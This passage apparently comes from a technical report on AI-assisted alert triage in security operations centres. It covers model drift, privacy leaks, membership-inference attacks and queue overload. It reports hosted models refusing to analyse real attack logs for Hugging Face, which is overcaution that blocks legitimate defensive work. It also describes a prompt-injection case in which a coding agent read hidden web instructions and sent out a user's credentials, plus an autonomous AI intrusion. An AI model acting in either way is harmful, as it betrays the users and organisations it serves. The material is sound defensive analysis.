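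Even when the order does change, the AUC may hardly fall. If the false-positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.62%, an extra 0.52% of harmless programs are flagged. Even if all of those went from scoring below every malicious program to scoring above every one, the AUC would fall by only 0.0052.

Canale found a much larger shift in a separate test of MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. He trained it without any harmless software built with one particular toolchain, the set of tools that turns source code into a finished program. At a threshold of 0.5, MalConv flagged 0.09% of harmless files from familiar toolchains for further analysis, but 29.9% of those from the unfamiliar one. At 10,000 harmless files a day, 9 files would need further analysis at the lower rate and 2,990 at the higher one.

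This time the AUC did fall, from 0.999993 to 0.958. The model had become useless at any strict setting, though that AUC could still look like a good result. With the threshold high enough to keep false positives on this software to 1%, it caught no malware. The test is severe, since a real company would rarely switch all its software to a toolchain the model had never seen. A second classifier, which used structural features of the files, kept an AUC of 0.9996, so the failure came largely from what MalConv had learned from the bytes.

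Canale recommends watching the alert rate at the chosen threshold. With the symbols used earlier for the base rate, the alert rate is

πr + (1 − π)f,

which is close to the false-positive rate f when malware is rare. The SOC can count alerts the same day, whereas calculating the AUC requires labels that may arrive weeks later or not at all.

A rising alert rate may also mean a real outbreak, and the rate can stay steady while the classifier misses attacks. In the eleven-month test, malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of the monthly total. The classifier caught 70% to 96% of this malware, compared with 97% to 99% of malware from familiar families. When malware is rare, these misses hardly change the number of alerts, so the SOC also needs a labelled sample. If it closes low-scoring alerts automatically, it should track the closure rate for each alert category.

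Scores that adapt to the data can also drift. Canale's recommended form of fusion divides a signal's score by 1 + f/10, where f here is the number of times a day its rule fires. A signal with a score of 0.9 from a rule that fires once a day has a weight of 0.82, which is enough to raise an alert by itself. If the rule fires 300 times a day, the weight falls to 0.03. When Canale added 300 new harmless programs a day to the simulated company, without changing the model, the rule or the threshold, fusion's detection rate for attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%.

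Retraining helps with gradual drift. In the eleven-month test, monthly retraining kept the detection rate between 96% and 99.5%. But each retrained model is a new version, so the SOC has to choose its threshold again, repeat the tests and sign the result before the scoring server loads it.

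## What can the pipeline reveal, and to whom?

A pipeline can run exactly the model that the SOC approved, score every alert correctly, and still leak the data it uses. To score the 02:14 sign-in, it combines the accountant's name, job, usual hours, hotel address and travel history. Perhaps no other system in the company holds all of that information.

### What is worth stealing

Logs contain the most personal data. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of language models in log analysis, lists user IDs, network addresses, machine names and infrastructure layout among the sensitive contents of logs. Passwords can also get into logs by accident. If someone types their password into the username box, the sign-in fails, and many systems record the password as the attempted username.

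An intruder who can read the alert queue learns what the SOC has noticed. They can take their time if an alert about their activity has been closed, and hurry or switch to another account if it is still open. This information loses most of its value within days, whereas personal data can stay sensitive for years.

Detection rules are often less secret than they seem, because many SOCs start from public collections. Canale modelled his signatures on two such collections, Sigma and the default rules of the program Falco. A SOC's exceptions to its rules are more useful to an attacker than the rules themselves. If the company ignores bulk copying by its backup account, a thief who knows this will look for that account's password. It would also help him to know that alerts scoring below 0.15 close automatically.

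Analysts' notes combine several of these secrets. A note such as "Confirmed by phone, travelling until Friday, using her sister's laptop" is enough for an impostor to sound convincing to the company's help desk. The SOC can't simply delete such notes, since it may need them to explain its decisions later.

### What a hosted model's supplier receives

Each prompt in Canale's pipeline contains up to 25 events and the person's role, team and working hours. At 85 alerts a day, the supplier receives at most 2,125 of the company's 422,500 daily events, or 0.5%. Nearly all the telemetry stays inside the company because the pipeline merges signals before calling the model.

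However, that 0.5% is the part the detectors flagged as suspicious. It covers staff who behaved oddly and break-ins that nobody has yet stopped. Anyone who could read the stored prompts would have a list of the company's probable incidents, in some cases before its own analysts had seen them.

*LLM4Log* warns that, even with a contract, a customer may have little visibility into how long a supplier keeps prompts, what else it does with them and which regions they pass through. A SOC can negotiate short retention, but it has to trust the supplier to delete the data. If the SOC uses a gateway, the gateway's logs may hold another copy.

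### Removing names and addresses

Removing sensitive data before it reaches a language model can limit what the pipeline reveals. *Policy-Guided Threat Hunting* (2026) describes a triage system that does this by replacing network addresses with pseudonyms. The same address always gets the same pseudonym, so the model can still link events that involve the same machine.

The pseudonyms should depend on a secret key. IPv4 has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so without a key, anyone who knew the method could compute the pseudonym of every address and look up the original.

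Pseudonyms also remove information the model could use. Replacing an address with "address-7731" hides the fact that it belongs to a hotel, which is half the explanation for the accountant's sign-in. The SOC can avoid some of this loss by enriching the alert first and sending "a hotel, in a country new to this account" in place of the address, but only for facts that somebody thought to compute in advance.

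Logs can identify people through more than addresses, but *SDLog* (2025) finds that research on anonymising logs has concentrated on addresses, with only a few studies covering several kinds of data. The accountant's name might appear in a file path, an email subject or a ticket. Her job may identify her even without her name. Canale's simulated company has 12 security engineers and two offices, so a prompt giving an engineer's role and office would narrow an alert to about six people if the engineers were split evenly between the offices. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a study of security and privacy in a system called Jev, cites work in which language models inferred people's age, location and occupation from indirect clues.

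Language models can do the redacting, but the results depend heavily on the prompt. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) tested three models on incident reports with planted personal and organisational details. The models removed too much when the prompt put privacy first, and leaked some of the planted details when it put usefulness first. In the second case, all three missed the same three internal addresses, so using one model to check another would not have caught them. A simple rule that removes every machine name removes the attacker's along with the victim's. The redacting model also has to run inside the company, or its supplier receives the unredacted text.

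### Leaks between tenants

A SOC that serves many customers can leak one customer's secrets to another through anything the customers share. For example, Sophos's AACT uses the fraction of alerts that analysts investigated across all its customers. With thousands of customers contributing, such a figure reveals almost nothing about any one of them.

Suppose, though, that only two customers use a product, and the SOC shows both the combined figures of 60 alerts and 12 investigations. One customer knows that 40 of the alerts and two of the investigations were its own, so it can work out that the other had 20 alerts and ten investigations and is probably dealing with an incident. AACT feeds the share into a model and doesn't display it, so a customer would have to work backwards from changes in scores, which is much harder. A provider can also leave out any category with too few contributors.

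Sharing whole alerts is riskier than sharing counts. If a language model receives another tenant's past alerts as worked examples, it may repeat a name from them in its explanation. An agent that remembers earlier cases could also repeat names from those cases. *Hidden Risks of Jev* cites an attack that recovered private information from an agent's memory just by querying the agent.

The software that selects examples and memories should therefore filter them by customer before they reach the model, since instructing the model to keep customers apart is a much weaker safeguard. With complete separation, though, a new customer would start with no history, and the system could not use an attack on one customer to help protect the others. A reasonable compromise is to share counts across customers but keep their text separate.

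### What a fine-tuned model remembers

Fine-tuning a model on alerts creates another copy of the data, in a form that is hard to inspect. *Hidden Risks of Jev* distinguishes two attacks on such a model. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. In data extraction, the attacker tries to make the model reproduce the record.

Extraction is worse for a SOC than membership inference, because the extracted record might contain a password. Membership inference can also matter, because an intruder who could reconstruct the log entry he caused might learn that the SOC had kept it as a training example. He would need almost the exact text, and he could learn this only after the next training run.

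Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, compare a fine-tuned model with the public model it started from. They take a passage and compute, for each token (a word or part of one), how much fine-tuning changed its log-probability:

δ = log p(fine-tuned) − log p(original).

They then keep only the tokens that the fine-tuned model failed to predict. Where it predicts correctly, the original model usually finds the token easy too, so the comparison reveals little. If the fine-tuned model guesses wrong but still gives the correct token a higher probability than before, it may have seen the passage in training. The attack adds up the increases in δ and the decreases separately and divides one total by the other:

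score = P / N,

where P is the sum of the increases and N the sum of the decreases, taken as a positive number. A score above a chosen threshold marks the passage as a training record.

The table shows the percentage of training records in a set of news articles that the attack identified when its threshold was set to wrongly mark 1% of other passages as training records. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute. It trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

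| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 98.6 | 7.7 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 99.0 | 17.6 |

Random guessing would identify 1% of the training records, so LoRA almost completely protected the smallest model. But on a different set of news texts, the attack identified 46.7% of the training records of a Llama 2 model tuned with LoRA. A SOC therefore can't rely on LoRA without testing its own model on its own data.

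The reliability of a positive result also depends on the base rate, the share of tested passages that are training records. If 1% of the passages an attacker tries are training records, a test that catches 82.6% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others would be right about 45% of the time when it flags a passage, which is a strong hint but far from proof.

Nobody seems to have published a test of either attack on a model trained with SOC alerts or logs. Ilić and colleagues used news, encyclopaedia articles, computer code, emails and medical abstracts. The nearest security study, *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* (2025), concerns models used to find weaknesses in software. Log entries are repetitive, so a model may retain fewer traces of any single one. But *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025)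 notes that the examples that models leak are often outliers, and in a SOC these would include the real attacks.

Safe triage may also conflict with confidentiality. Canale's small model wrongly closed far fewer attacks after a second round of supervised training. Ilić and colleagues attribute the strong memorisation in fine-tuned models to small datasets and repeated passes over them. Canale used only 1,208 alerts, so the second round may also have made his model memorise more of them. He didn't test this, and his alerts describe simulated people, so no real data were at risk.

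The attack needs the probabilities the model gives to each token. A triage service that returns only a verdict does not expose them to ordinary users, but anyone who steals the model file can compute them. The SOC should protect that file as carefully as the alerts used to train the model. A classifier trained on counts and proportions, such as AACT, cannot reproduce log text, though membership inference can work on classifiers too.

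### Scores that outsiders can see

Even a model that memorises nothing can reveal how it classifies inputs. Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, published code that copied part of a commercial email filter. They had presented the work at the DerbyCon security conference that year.

Proofpoint's filter wrote its spam scores into message headers. Only the recipient should have received these scores, but if someone wrote to an address that didn't exist, a mail server behind the filter could return the message to the sender with the scores still attached. A sender could collect many scored emails this way and train a model to predict the scores.

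The copy lets an attacker see which words improve a score and test drafts without sending them. *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes using this information to write malicious emails that score well. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, the researchers used the copy to get past the live system.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rates the flaw 3.7 out of 10. The company says the copied score was an intermediate figure in a spam engine, and that the product did not use this figure directly to block spam or at all to detect malware. It also updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers had a second engine that adapted to each recipient. These are good reasons to think a copy would go out of date and miss part of the defence, but they don't contradict the finding that outsiders could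 build one. Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail to invalid addresses before it reached other servers, and said they could remove the header without making the filter less effective.

A simple scorer shows how much an exposed number can give away. With the invented classifier from the accountant's case, anyone who sees a score s can work back to the sum of weights z:

z = ln(s / (1 − s)).

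A familiar browser gives a score of 0.12, so z is about −2.0. An unfamiliar one gives 0.23, so z is about −1.2. The difference of 0.8 is the weight for an unfamiliar browser. If the model had 50 yes-or-no features and an attacker could switch them on one at a time, he would need only 51 exact scores to recover every weight. Decision trees and neural networks take more queries, and the result is usually an approximation, as it was for Proofpoint.

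In a SOC, scores could leak through a customer's dashboard or an automatic reply to someone who reports a phishing email. An attacker might become a customer and trigger alerts on his own machines. Showing only whether an alert is open or closed reveals much less per query, but verdicts alone can still help an attacker. The attacker who rewrote cover stories in Canale's test saw nothing else. Hiding scores also takes useful information away from honest customers, some of whom used Proofpoint's header to see why the filter had treated a message as it did.

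### When an agent can send data out

The leaks so far require somebody to extract information from the pipeline. An AI agent can also deliver it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together expose an agent to theft:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally.

Injected text can direct such an agent to find secret data and send it to the attacker. Even without an email tool, the agent might send the data by loading an image from the attacker's website with the data in the requested address, or by showing the user a link that contains it. Willison describes one tool for the code-sharing site GitHub that combined all three capabilities, because it could read public messages from strangers, open private code and publish changes.

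He later included a similar case in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. The security company PromptArmor hid instructions in tiny type on a web page made to look like a technical guide. Google's programming tool Antigravity read the page, gathered credentials and code from the user's files, and sent them out by opening a malicious site.

A triage agent has the first two capabilities by design, since it reads private telemetry that includes text from strangers. Its investigation tools may add the third, the ability to send data out. Ndichu and colleagues list threat-intelligence services and network utilities among the tools that SOC agents use. Even a domain lookup can send data out, because the domain name can carry information and the request may reach a server that the domain's owner controls.

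Willison doubts that filters for injected text are enough, and calls a 95% detection rate a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker with 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Suppliers have mostly fixed the cases he describes by blocking the route by which data could leave, which works however the attacker words the text.

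Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Without human approval or another reliable check, an agent may have at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. Help Net Security describes this as a limit on Willison's three capabilities, but Meta's third property is broader because it includes actions such as closing an alert, which changes state even if no data leave the company.

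| Triage agent | All three of Willison's capabilities? | Allowed by Meta's rule without further checks? |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests a verdict to an analyst, with no outside connection | No | Yes |
| Closes alerts, with no outside connection | No | No |
| Investigates with web lookups | Yes | No |

The second row describes Canale's basic pipeline, which can't send telemetry to an attacker but can miss an attack. Meta's rule covers both dangers, which makes it harder for a SOC to follow.

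The rule also permits an agent to read untrusted text and change state if it has no access to private data. Willison (writing as simonw, 2025) objects in *New prompt injection papers* that such an agent can still do harm. This combination would be unsafe in a SOC, for example if an agent saw only the thief's browser text and could close the alert. Meta says that following the rule doesn't make an agent safe from every threat, and mentions users who approve a warning without reading it.

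Meta also allows an agent to change properties during a session if the change stops untrusted text from causing harm. A triage agent could make its outside lookups first, with no access to telemetry, and then permanently lose its outside connection before it reads the private records. It then couldn't look up a suspicious domain that it finds in those records, but ordinary software could do that lookup for it, provided the model can't choose what the request contains.

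### Training together without pooling alerts

Organisations that want to learn from each other's attacks can use federated learning, in which each SOC trains on its own alerts and shares only changes to the model. In the basic version, a coordinator combines the participants' weights:

w = Σ (nₖ / n) wₖ,

where wₖ are the weights from SOC k, nₖ is its number of alerts and n is the total. The coordinator sends the result back, and everyone trains again.

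Each participant keeps its own alerts, but the weights it shares depend on them and can reveal something about them. Differential privacy limits this leak by adding carefully measured noise, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Participants' alerts may also differ so much that a model averaged over a bank and a hospital suits neither. Any participant can also corrupt the common model, as in the poisoning attack on jointly trained decision trees.

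None of the 87 core studies in the survey by Ndichu and colleagues implements federated learning for alert screening. Ndichu and colleagues report that it can perform nearly as well as central training in the related field of intrusion detection. It is therefore worth trying, but it is much too early to choose it for a SOC on this evidence.

### Running the model locally

With a local model, no prompts go to an outside supplier. Canale compared local and hosted models at the end of his complete pipeline, where 25 detected attacks depended on the model's verdict.

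| Model | Attacks lost, out of 25 | False positives a day |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4, hosted | 0 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, hosted | 1 | 11.1 |
| Local, one supervised round | 15 | 2.2 |
| Local, one supervised round, then reinforcement learning | 4 | 7.5 |
| Local, two supervised rounds | 0 | 10.2 |

The best local version missed no attacks and left 4.4 more false positives a day than Gemini 4. At five minutes each, these would take an analyst about 22 minutes a day, a small amount of extra work for keeping the telemetry in-house. However, a SOC that chose a local version by false positives alone would pick the one that missed 15 attacks. That version always gave a confidence of 0.9, which just met the pipeline's threshold for closing an alert, so the threshold never stopped it from closing one.

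The tie at zero is also less certain than it looks. If attacks were independent, a model that loses 11% of them would still lose none out of 25 about one time in twenty. Gemini 4 lost four attacks in three further simulated worlds, and Canale validated the local model only on the first three worlds.

The local model answered in 0.26 to 0.66 seconds, compared with 7.3 seconds for Gemini 4, but it cost more to run. Reserving a graphics processor for two days cost about $190, while the hosted calls cost about $2. The pipeline made about 80 calls a day, and would need to make roughly 7,700 a day before the processor became cheaper.

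Longer investigations make a hosted model more expensive. In the tests by Tsegai and colleagues, a hosted model cost between $0.016 and $0.109 per alert, depending on how it investigated. At the upper price, $95 a day pays for about 870 alerts. A SOC that handles more alerts than that each day might save money by using its own processor, if a small local model could carry out the same investigation. Neither study tested whether it could.

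*Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) proposes keeping sensitive analysis on the organisation's own machines and using a cloud service only for light routing. This reduces what the supplier sees, though even routing information can reveal that an incident is under way. A local model does not protect against theft by injection, because if it reads the attacker's text and can open web pages, it can send out the same data as a hosted model.

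## What happens when alerts outrun the model or the analysts?

A SOC has to keep its telemetry, its scorer and its analysts' time available. A local model keeps telemetry inside the company, but its processor can score only so many alerts at once. A hosted model can slow down or stop responding. Either problem could leave the accountant's 02:14 alert without a score. The alert is also useless if the sign-in record never reaches the SIEM, or if no analyst has time to open the alert before a thief changes the payroll.

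### Telemetry that never arrives

In September 2024, Microsoft lost some of its customers' security logs for more than two weeks. According to the company's preliminary review, quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*, the cause was a bug in a monitoring agent that uploads logs, triggered by a fix for a different bug. Cybersecurity Dive lists Entra, which handles sign-ins, and Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, among the affected products.

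TechRadar's *Microsoft says it has lost 'weeks' worth of security logs* dates the malfunction to 2–19 September and reports that Microsoft told customers the gaps in the security logs might have affected their ability to detect threats or generate alerts. Techzine reports that Microsoft began investigating on 6 September and did not fix the problem until the 30th. Microsoft ruled out an attack as the cause. How many attacks the gap hid is hard to know because the evidence would have been in the missing logs.

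Lost telemetry is easy to overlook because it looks like a quiet night. A SOC can watch for sudden drops in the number of records from each source, but a partial loss may look like normal variation. Test records help. If a program makes a known sign-in every five minutes and the pipeline is losing 10% of records at random, the chance that at least one of the 12 test records goes missing within an hour is

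1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%.

Numbered messages, as in signed syslog, reveal gaps more directly.

The effect of losing logs depends on which ones are lost. When Canale delayed the simulated company's records and dropped 2% of them, the share of attacks that fusion found fell from 62% to 58%. In a separate test, removing all records of what programs did on the servers reduced that share from 72% to 28%. Removing the performance metrics and traces, which made up 14% of all events, made no measurable difference.

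### How a queue grows

Suppose the scorer can handle 300 alerts a minute, and a badly written rule raises the arrival rate to 400 for an hour. The backlog at the end of the hour is

(400 − 300) × 60 = 6,000 alerts.

If the scorer takes alerts in order of arrival, the last one in that hour waits 20 minutes. If arrivals then fall to 200 a minute, the backlog shrinks by 100 a minute and clears in another hour. Arrivals over the two hours average 300 a minute, which the scorer can handle, yet the average alert waits ten minutes. If arrivals instead fell only to 290 a minute, clearing the backlog would take ten hours.

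A slow model can still keep up if it works on many alerts at once. At 300 alerts a minute, five arrive every second. Gemini 4 took about 6.1 seconds per alert in one of Canale's tests, so the pipeline would need about 31 calls in progress at any moment. A supplier's rate limit might not allow that many.

### Queue, drop or shed

An overloaded pipeline can queue everything, discard new arrivals until it catches up, or drop the least useful logs first. Canale compared these rules by replaying 36 hours of simulated events faster than a detector could process them. The test covered raw events waiting for a detector, so it doesn't show what happens to alerts waiting for analysts.

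The table shows the share of attacks found and the 99th-percentile detection delays on the simulated clock. The first column is an estimate based on the throughput reported for this type of pipeline.

| Arrivals compared with capacity | Queue everything | Drop new events | Shed metrics and traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a third | 70.0%, 10 seconds | 70.0%, with 0.2% of events dropped | 70.0%, 18 seconds |
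| About equal | 70.0%, 4.7 hours | 68.7%, with 25% dropped | 69.0%, 3.8 hours |
| Three to four times | 70.0%, 85 hours | 42.9%, with 72% dropped | 69.0%, 62 hours |
| About ten times | 70.0%, 315 hours | 26.3%, with 92% dropped | 69.0%, 255 hours |

With queueing, every attack the detector could find was eventually caught, but most thieves would have finished long before a 315-hour (13-day) delay ended. Delays were already hours long when average arrivals roughly equalled capacity, because daytime peaks were well above the average. Canale therefore recommends planning capacity for peak arrivals.

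He describes the loss of detections as proportional to the share of events dropped, but his figures show a smaller loss at first. Dropping 25% of events lost only about 2% of detections, and dropping 72% lost about 39%. This is probably because many attacks leave several records, and one may be enough to raise an alert.

Shedding kept nearly all the detections, but delays were still long because 86% of the events remained. Shedding alone can handle arrivals only up to about 1.16 times capacity. The choice of what to shed depends on the attacks in the simulation. A real attacker who knew which logs a SOC discards under load could try to leave evidence only in those.

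### Enough computing, too few analysts

Adding machines can fix slow detectors fairly cheaply. When Canale multiplied the simulated company's staff and traffic by ten, detection still cost less than $0.0003 per million events. But within the limit of ten false positives a day, the share of attacks found by one pipeline, which combined tuned rules with fusion, fell from 62% to 32%. False positives from signature rules rose from about 4,600 a day to 65,000.

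Part of this fall comes from fixing the limit at ten false alarms a day. A company ten times larger would probably employ more analysts, who could read more. The result applies to a SOC whose company grows while its own staff does not, which is common enough to matter. Such a SOC needs better ranking more than faster computers, because each real attack has to be picked out from ten times as much harmless activity.

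*Machine Learning and Optimization Framework for Efficient Alert Management* (Ghadermazi, Shah and Jajodia, 2024) examined one organisation's real alerts from an eight-hour shift with five analysts. There were 931 alerts, and a first look at each took about three minutes when the analyst had the right skills. The alerts therefore needed 2,793 minutes, but the analysts had 2,400, about 14% too few. Even with perfect assignments, 131 alerts would have remained at the end of the shift, and the backlog would never clear if every shift were like this one.

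The way alerts were assigned made the shortage worse, because an analyst with none of the skills an alert required took about six minutes to investigate it. Ghadermazi and colleagues grouped similar alerts and gave each group to analysts with suitable skills. By their calculation, analysts could then investigate 680 alerts, compared with 529 when each took the next alert in turn, which would cut the backlog by 38%, from 402 to 251. The paper reports a reduction of 60.16%, probably because it also counts alerts that the system removed as duplicates or already settled. The comparison uses average investigation times, so a trial with analysts could give different results.

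Security vendors often publish surveys of uninvestigated alerts. IT-Online (2026) reports one by Prophet Security, whose product is meant to solve this problem. The 250 respondents said their organisations left an average of 28% of alerts uninvestigated. They also reported that the average investigation took about 75 minutes, and more than a quarter said their organisations received over 500 alerts a day. At 75 minutes each, investigating 72% of 500 alerts would take 450 hours a day, or 56 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Some respondents' organisations may employ that many, but it seems more likely that respondents counted quick looks as investigations.

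### Flooding the queue on purpose

An attacker can create a shortage of analysts' time. ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US research organisation MITRE, has an entry called *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*. It describes adversaries who send data that triggers extra detections, so that analysts waste time on them. It also covers flooding an AI agent with minor events or actions that need human approval. The entry shows that security researchers recognise the technique, but not that it is common.

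Suppose five analysts each spend three minutes on an alert, so the team reads 100 an hour. An attacker triggers 600 alerts with sign-in attempts from many addresses, then signs in with an accountant's password, which triggers one more. If the analysts work in order of arrival, they won't reach the alert for the successful sign-in for six hours.

Sorting alerts by score makes it harder for the thief to delay review of his sign-in with false alerts. The sign-in scored 0.38 in the earlier example, so false alerts delay it only if they score at least that high. The SIEM could also merge repeated alerts about the same account or address, though a thief can avoid some of this merging by spreading the attempts over many accounts and addresses.

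A SOC's response to a flood of alerts can do more damage than the flood itself. If the SOC silences the rule producing the false alerts, it also loses that rule's alerts about real attacks. In the Prophet Security survey, 40% of respondents said their organisations had disabled detection rules, or considered it, because they couldn't investigate the alerts. It is safer to limit how much of the queue any one source can fill and keep the rule active for all other sources.

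### An attacker who knows the order

Even without a flood of alerts, an attacker who knows which alerts a SOC reads first can choose an attack that triggers the others. Suppose the SOC has time to read only one of two types of alert. A missed type A attack causes a loss of 10 units, and a missed type B attack causes a loss of 5. If the SOC always reads type A alerts, the attacker uses type B attacks and causes a loss of 5 every time.

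Suppose instead that the SOC reads type A alerts with probability p and type B alerts otherwise. The expected loss is 10(1 − p) if the attacker uses A and 5p if he uses B. These are equal when p = 2/3, and the expected loss is then about 3.3 whichever he chooses. Knowing p doesn't help the attacker as long as he can't predict which type the SOC will read on the day.

*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) extended this idea to realistic numbers of alerts. In each half-hour period of the game, the attacker sees all the waiting alerts and carries out attacks within a budget. The attacks raise new alerts, which mix with the false ones. The defender sees only how many alerts of each type are waiting, and chooses how many of each to inspect within a separate budget. An attack succeeds if the defender inspects none of its alerts. The attacker's gain equals the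 defender's loss.

If an attack raises s of the N alerts of one type and the defender inspects m of those N at random, the attack escapes with probability

C(N − s, m) / C(N, m),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. If it raises several types of alert, the probabilities multiply.

Neither side can list every possible policy. Tong and colleagues therefore started with one simple policy for each side and calculated each side's best random mixture of its available policies. They then used reinforcement learning to train a new policy for each side against the other's mixture, added the new policies and repeated the process. The process converged in fewer than 15 rounds.

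They tested the result with Suricata, an open-source program that detects attacks in network traffic, on recordings of seven kinds of attack. The harmless traffic came from only ten computers, so they multiplied its false alerts by 100. This produced about 91,800 false alerts every half hour, of which the defender could typically inspect 1,000.

Suricata's fixed priorities are easy to exploit in this setting. Its top priority level contains 48,100 of the false alerts, enough to use up all 1,000 inspections. An attack that exploits Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software, raises 14 alerts, all of lower priority, so nobody inspects them. Four of these belong to a type with only about 1,600 false alerts. If the defender spent every inspection on that type, the attack would escape only 2% of the time. But an attacker who knew this could switch to a denial-of-service attack, which raises a different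 type of alert, so the defender has to keep varying which types to inspect.

The learned policy did about 50% better than spreading inspections evenly over the alert types, and Suricata's own priorities did worst. Wrong guesses about the attacker's budget reduced performance by only about 5%. In a second test, on card fraud, the learned policy usually did at least 25% better than the alternatives. One alternative beat it by 8% to 13% against an attacker who chose the most damaging attacks, but lost nearly 18% of its performance when the attacker adapted.

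These results support choosing some of the alerts analysts read at random, but they don't establish exactly how much a SOC would gain. The game assumes that analysts always recognise an attack when they open an alert about it, but tired analysts are less reliable. It also draws false alerts from a fixed distribution, so it doesn't test deliberate flooding. A SOC could get part of the benefit without training a model by reserving a few of each day's inspections for alerts picked at random from the bottom of the queue.

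### When the scorer stops answering

If the scorer fails, the pipeline still has to route alerts that have no score. The worst response is to close them all, which can happen by accident if the software records a missing score as zero, because zero is below the closure threshold of 0.15. The code therefore needs a separate value for "no score" and a rule for routing those alerts.

| Response | What it costs |
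|---|---|
| Send everything to people | Analysts' time, and long delays if there are too many alerts |
| Fall back on fixed rules | Missed attacks that the rules don't cover, and an order that attackers can learn |
| Hold alerts until the scorer recovers | Time for the attacker, and a backlog after the outage |

Sending everything to analysts works if the earlier stages already remove most of the noise. Canale's full pipeline produced 17.8 false positives a day without a language model and 5.8 with Gemini 4, and found the same share of attacks either way. At five minutes each, the extra 12 take analysts an hour a day. But a SOC that normally reads 101 of its 10,000 daily alerts can't read all of them.

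Fixed rules are quick and need no model, so a SOC can fall back on them during an outage. In Canale's comparison of detection methods, with at most ten false positives a day, rules with carefully maintained exceptions found 52% of attacks and tuned fusion over linked accounts and machines found 71%. Switching to fixed rules might cause a similar drop in detections, though the study didn't test this.

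Holding alerts during an outage loses none of them, but the backlog can take hours to clear after the outage ends. If 200 alerts arrive every minute during a two-hour outage, 24,000 are waiting when the scorer returns. If it then scores 300 a minute while 200 keep arriving, it needs another four hours to catch up.

Combining responses makes more sense than relying on any one. The company could send payroll alerts to people immediately, apply fixed rules to familiar types, and hold the rest for at most 15 minutes before a person looks at them. Canale's pipeline already does part of this. It sends its most serious alerts to analysts without calling the model, so during an outage analysts would still have received alerts for most of the attacks it detected.

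Attackers can also cause the outage. MITRE's *Denial of AI Service* describes flooding a model with requests or sending it inputs designed to waste computation. If a SOC's fallback rules close more alerts than its scorer does, an attacker has a reason to overload the scorer before signing in.

### Quotas and runaway spending

If the model is hosted, an overload may first appear as a higher bill. MITRE's *Cost Harvesting* describes attackers who deliberately increase what a victim pays for AI. They can send huge numbers of ordinary requests, a few very demanding ones, or text that makes an agent keep working. MITRE's *Excessive Queries* adds that automatic scaling, which rents more capacity as demand rises, can turn a surge of requests into a lasting expense.

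Runaway calls can happen without an attacker. Help Net Security describes a case from Mandiant in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, which ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted business transactions. This was not a SOC agent, and its calls cost over $3 each on average. The Gemini 4 calls in Canale's pipeline cost about $0.009 each, so 15,000 would cost about $135. A pipeline that makes one short call per alert is therefore unlikely to produce such a bill. An agent that chooses how many searches to run is a greater risk, especially if each search adds text to the next request.

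A spending limit prevents further losses but can also keep the model from scoring alerts. If the whole SOC shares one daily quota, an attacker who uses it up by noon disables scoring for the rest of the day. Limiting calls per alert and per source contains a runaway agent without affecting other alerts. The SOC should also get a warning well before it reaches the overall limit, and alerts that exceed the limit need the same fallback as in an outage.

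Reducing unnecessary model calls helps too. Canale avoided 19% of model calls by sending the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. This changed no decisions because the pipeline would never have let the model close those alerts. Mandiant recommends small models for routine tasks such as parsing alerts, and larger ones for complex investigations.

### Models that refuse to analyse an attack

A hosted model may refuse a request even when it is running normally and there is money left in the budget. In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how language-model triage helped flag the intrusion. The company then wanted to use models to analyse the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events.

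Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but the suppliers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis then took hours instead of the days such work usually takes. The company's account refers to several models that refused, but Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) mentions only one, an unnamed US model.

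The incident confirms that refusals can obstruct a real investigation, but the company's account gives no refusal rate. The refusals affected the later analysis, and nothing in the account suggests that they stopped the company's triage. Triage prompts contain shorter extracts, but these can include the same kinds of command.

Unlike an ordinary outage, a refusal depends on what the alert contains. Suppose a model refuses 20% of alerts about real attacks and 1% of harmless ones, and half of the alerts it receives are real. About 95% of the refused alerts are then real attacks. If the pipeline held them until the model answered, or treated the refusal as a low score, it would delay or close the alerts that most need attention. Refused alerts should go to a person or a second model. An attacker could also plant attack commands in harmless requests to trigger refusals and fill the analysts'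 queue.

Hugging Face advises defenders to test a capable model on their own machines before an incident, but stresses that it does not oppose safety measures on hosted models. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also recommends planning for refusals when choosing investigation tools. The backup model needn't run all the time, since that would be expensive for a small SOC, but the team should know how long it takes to start and should test it on attack logs from past incidents.

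## What may a model close or trigger on its own?

Even a model that promptly returns a result for every alert needs limits on what those results can close or trigger. Setting these limits is a matter of authorisation, which applies to people as well as programs.

### Seven permissions

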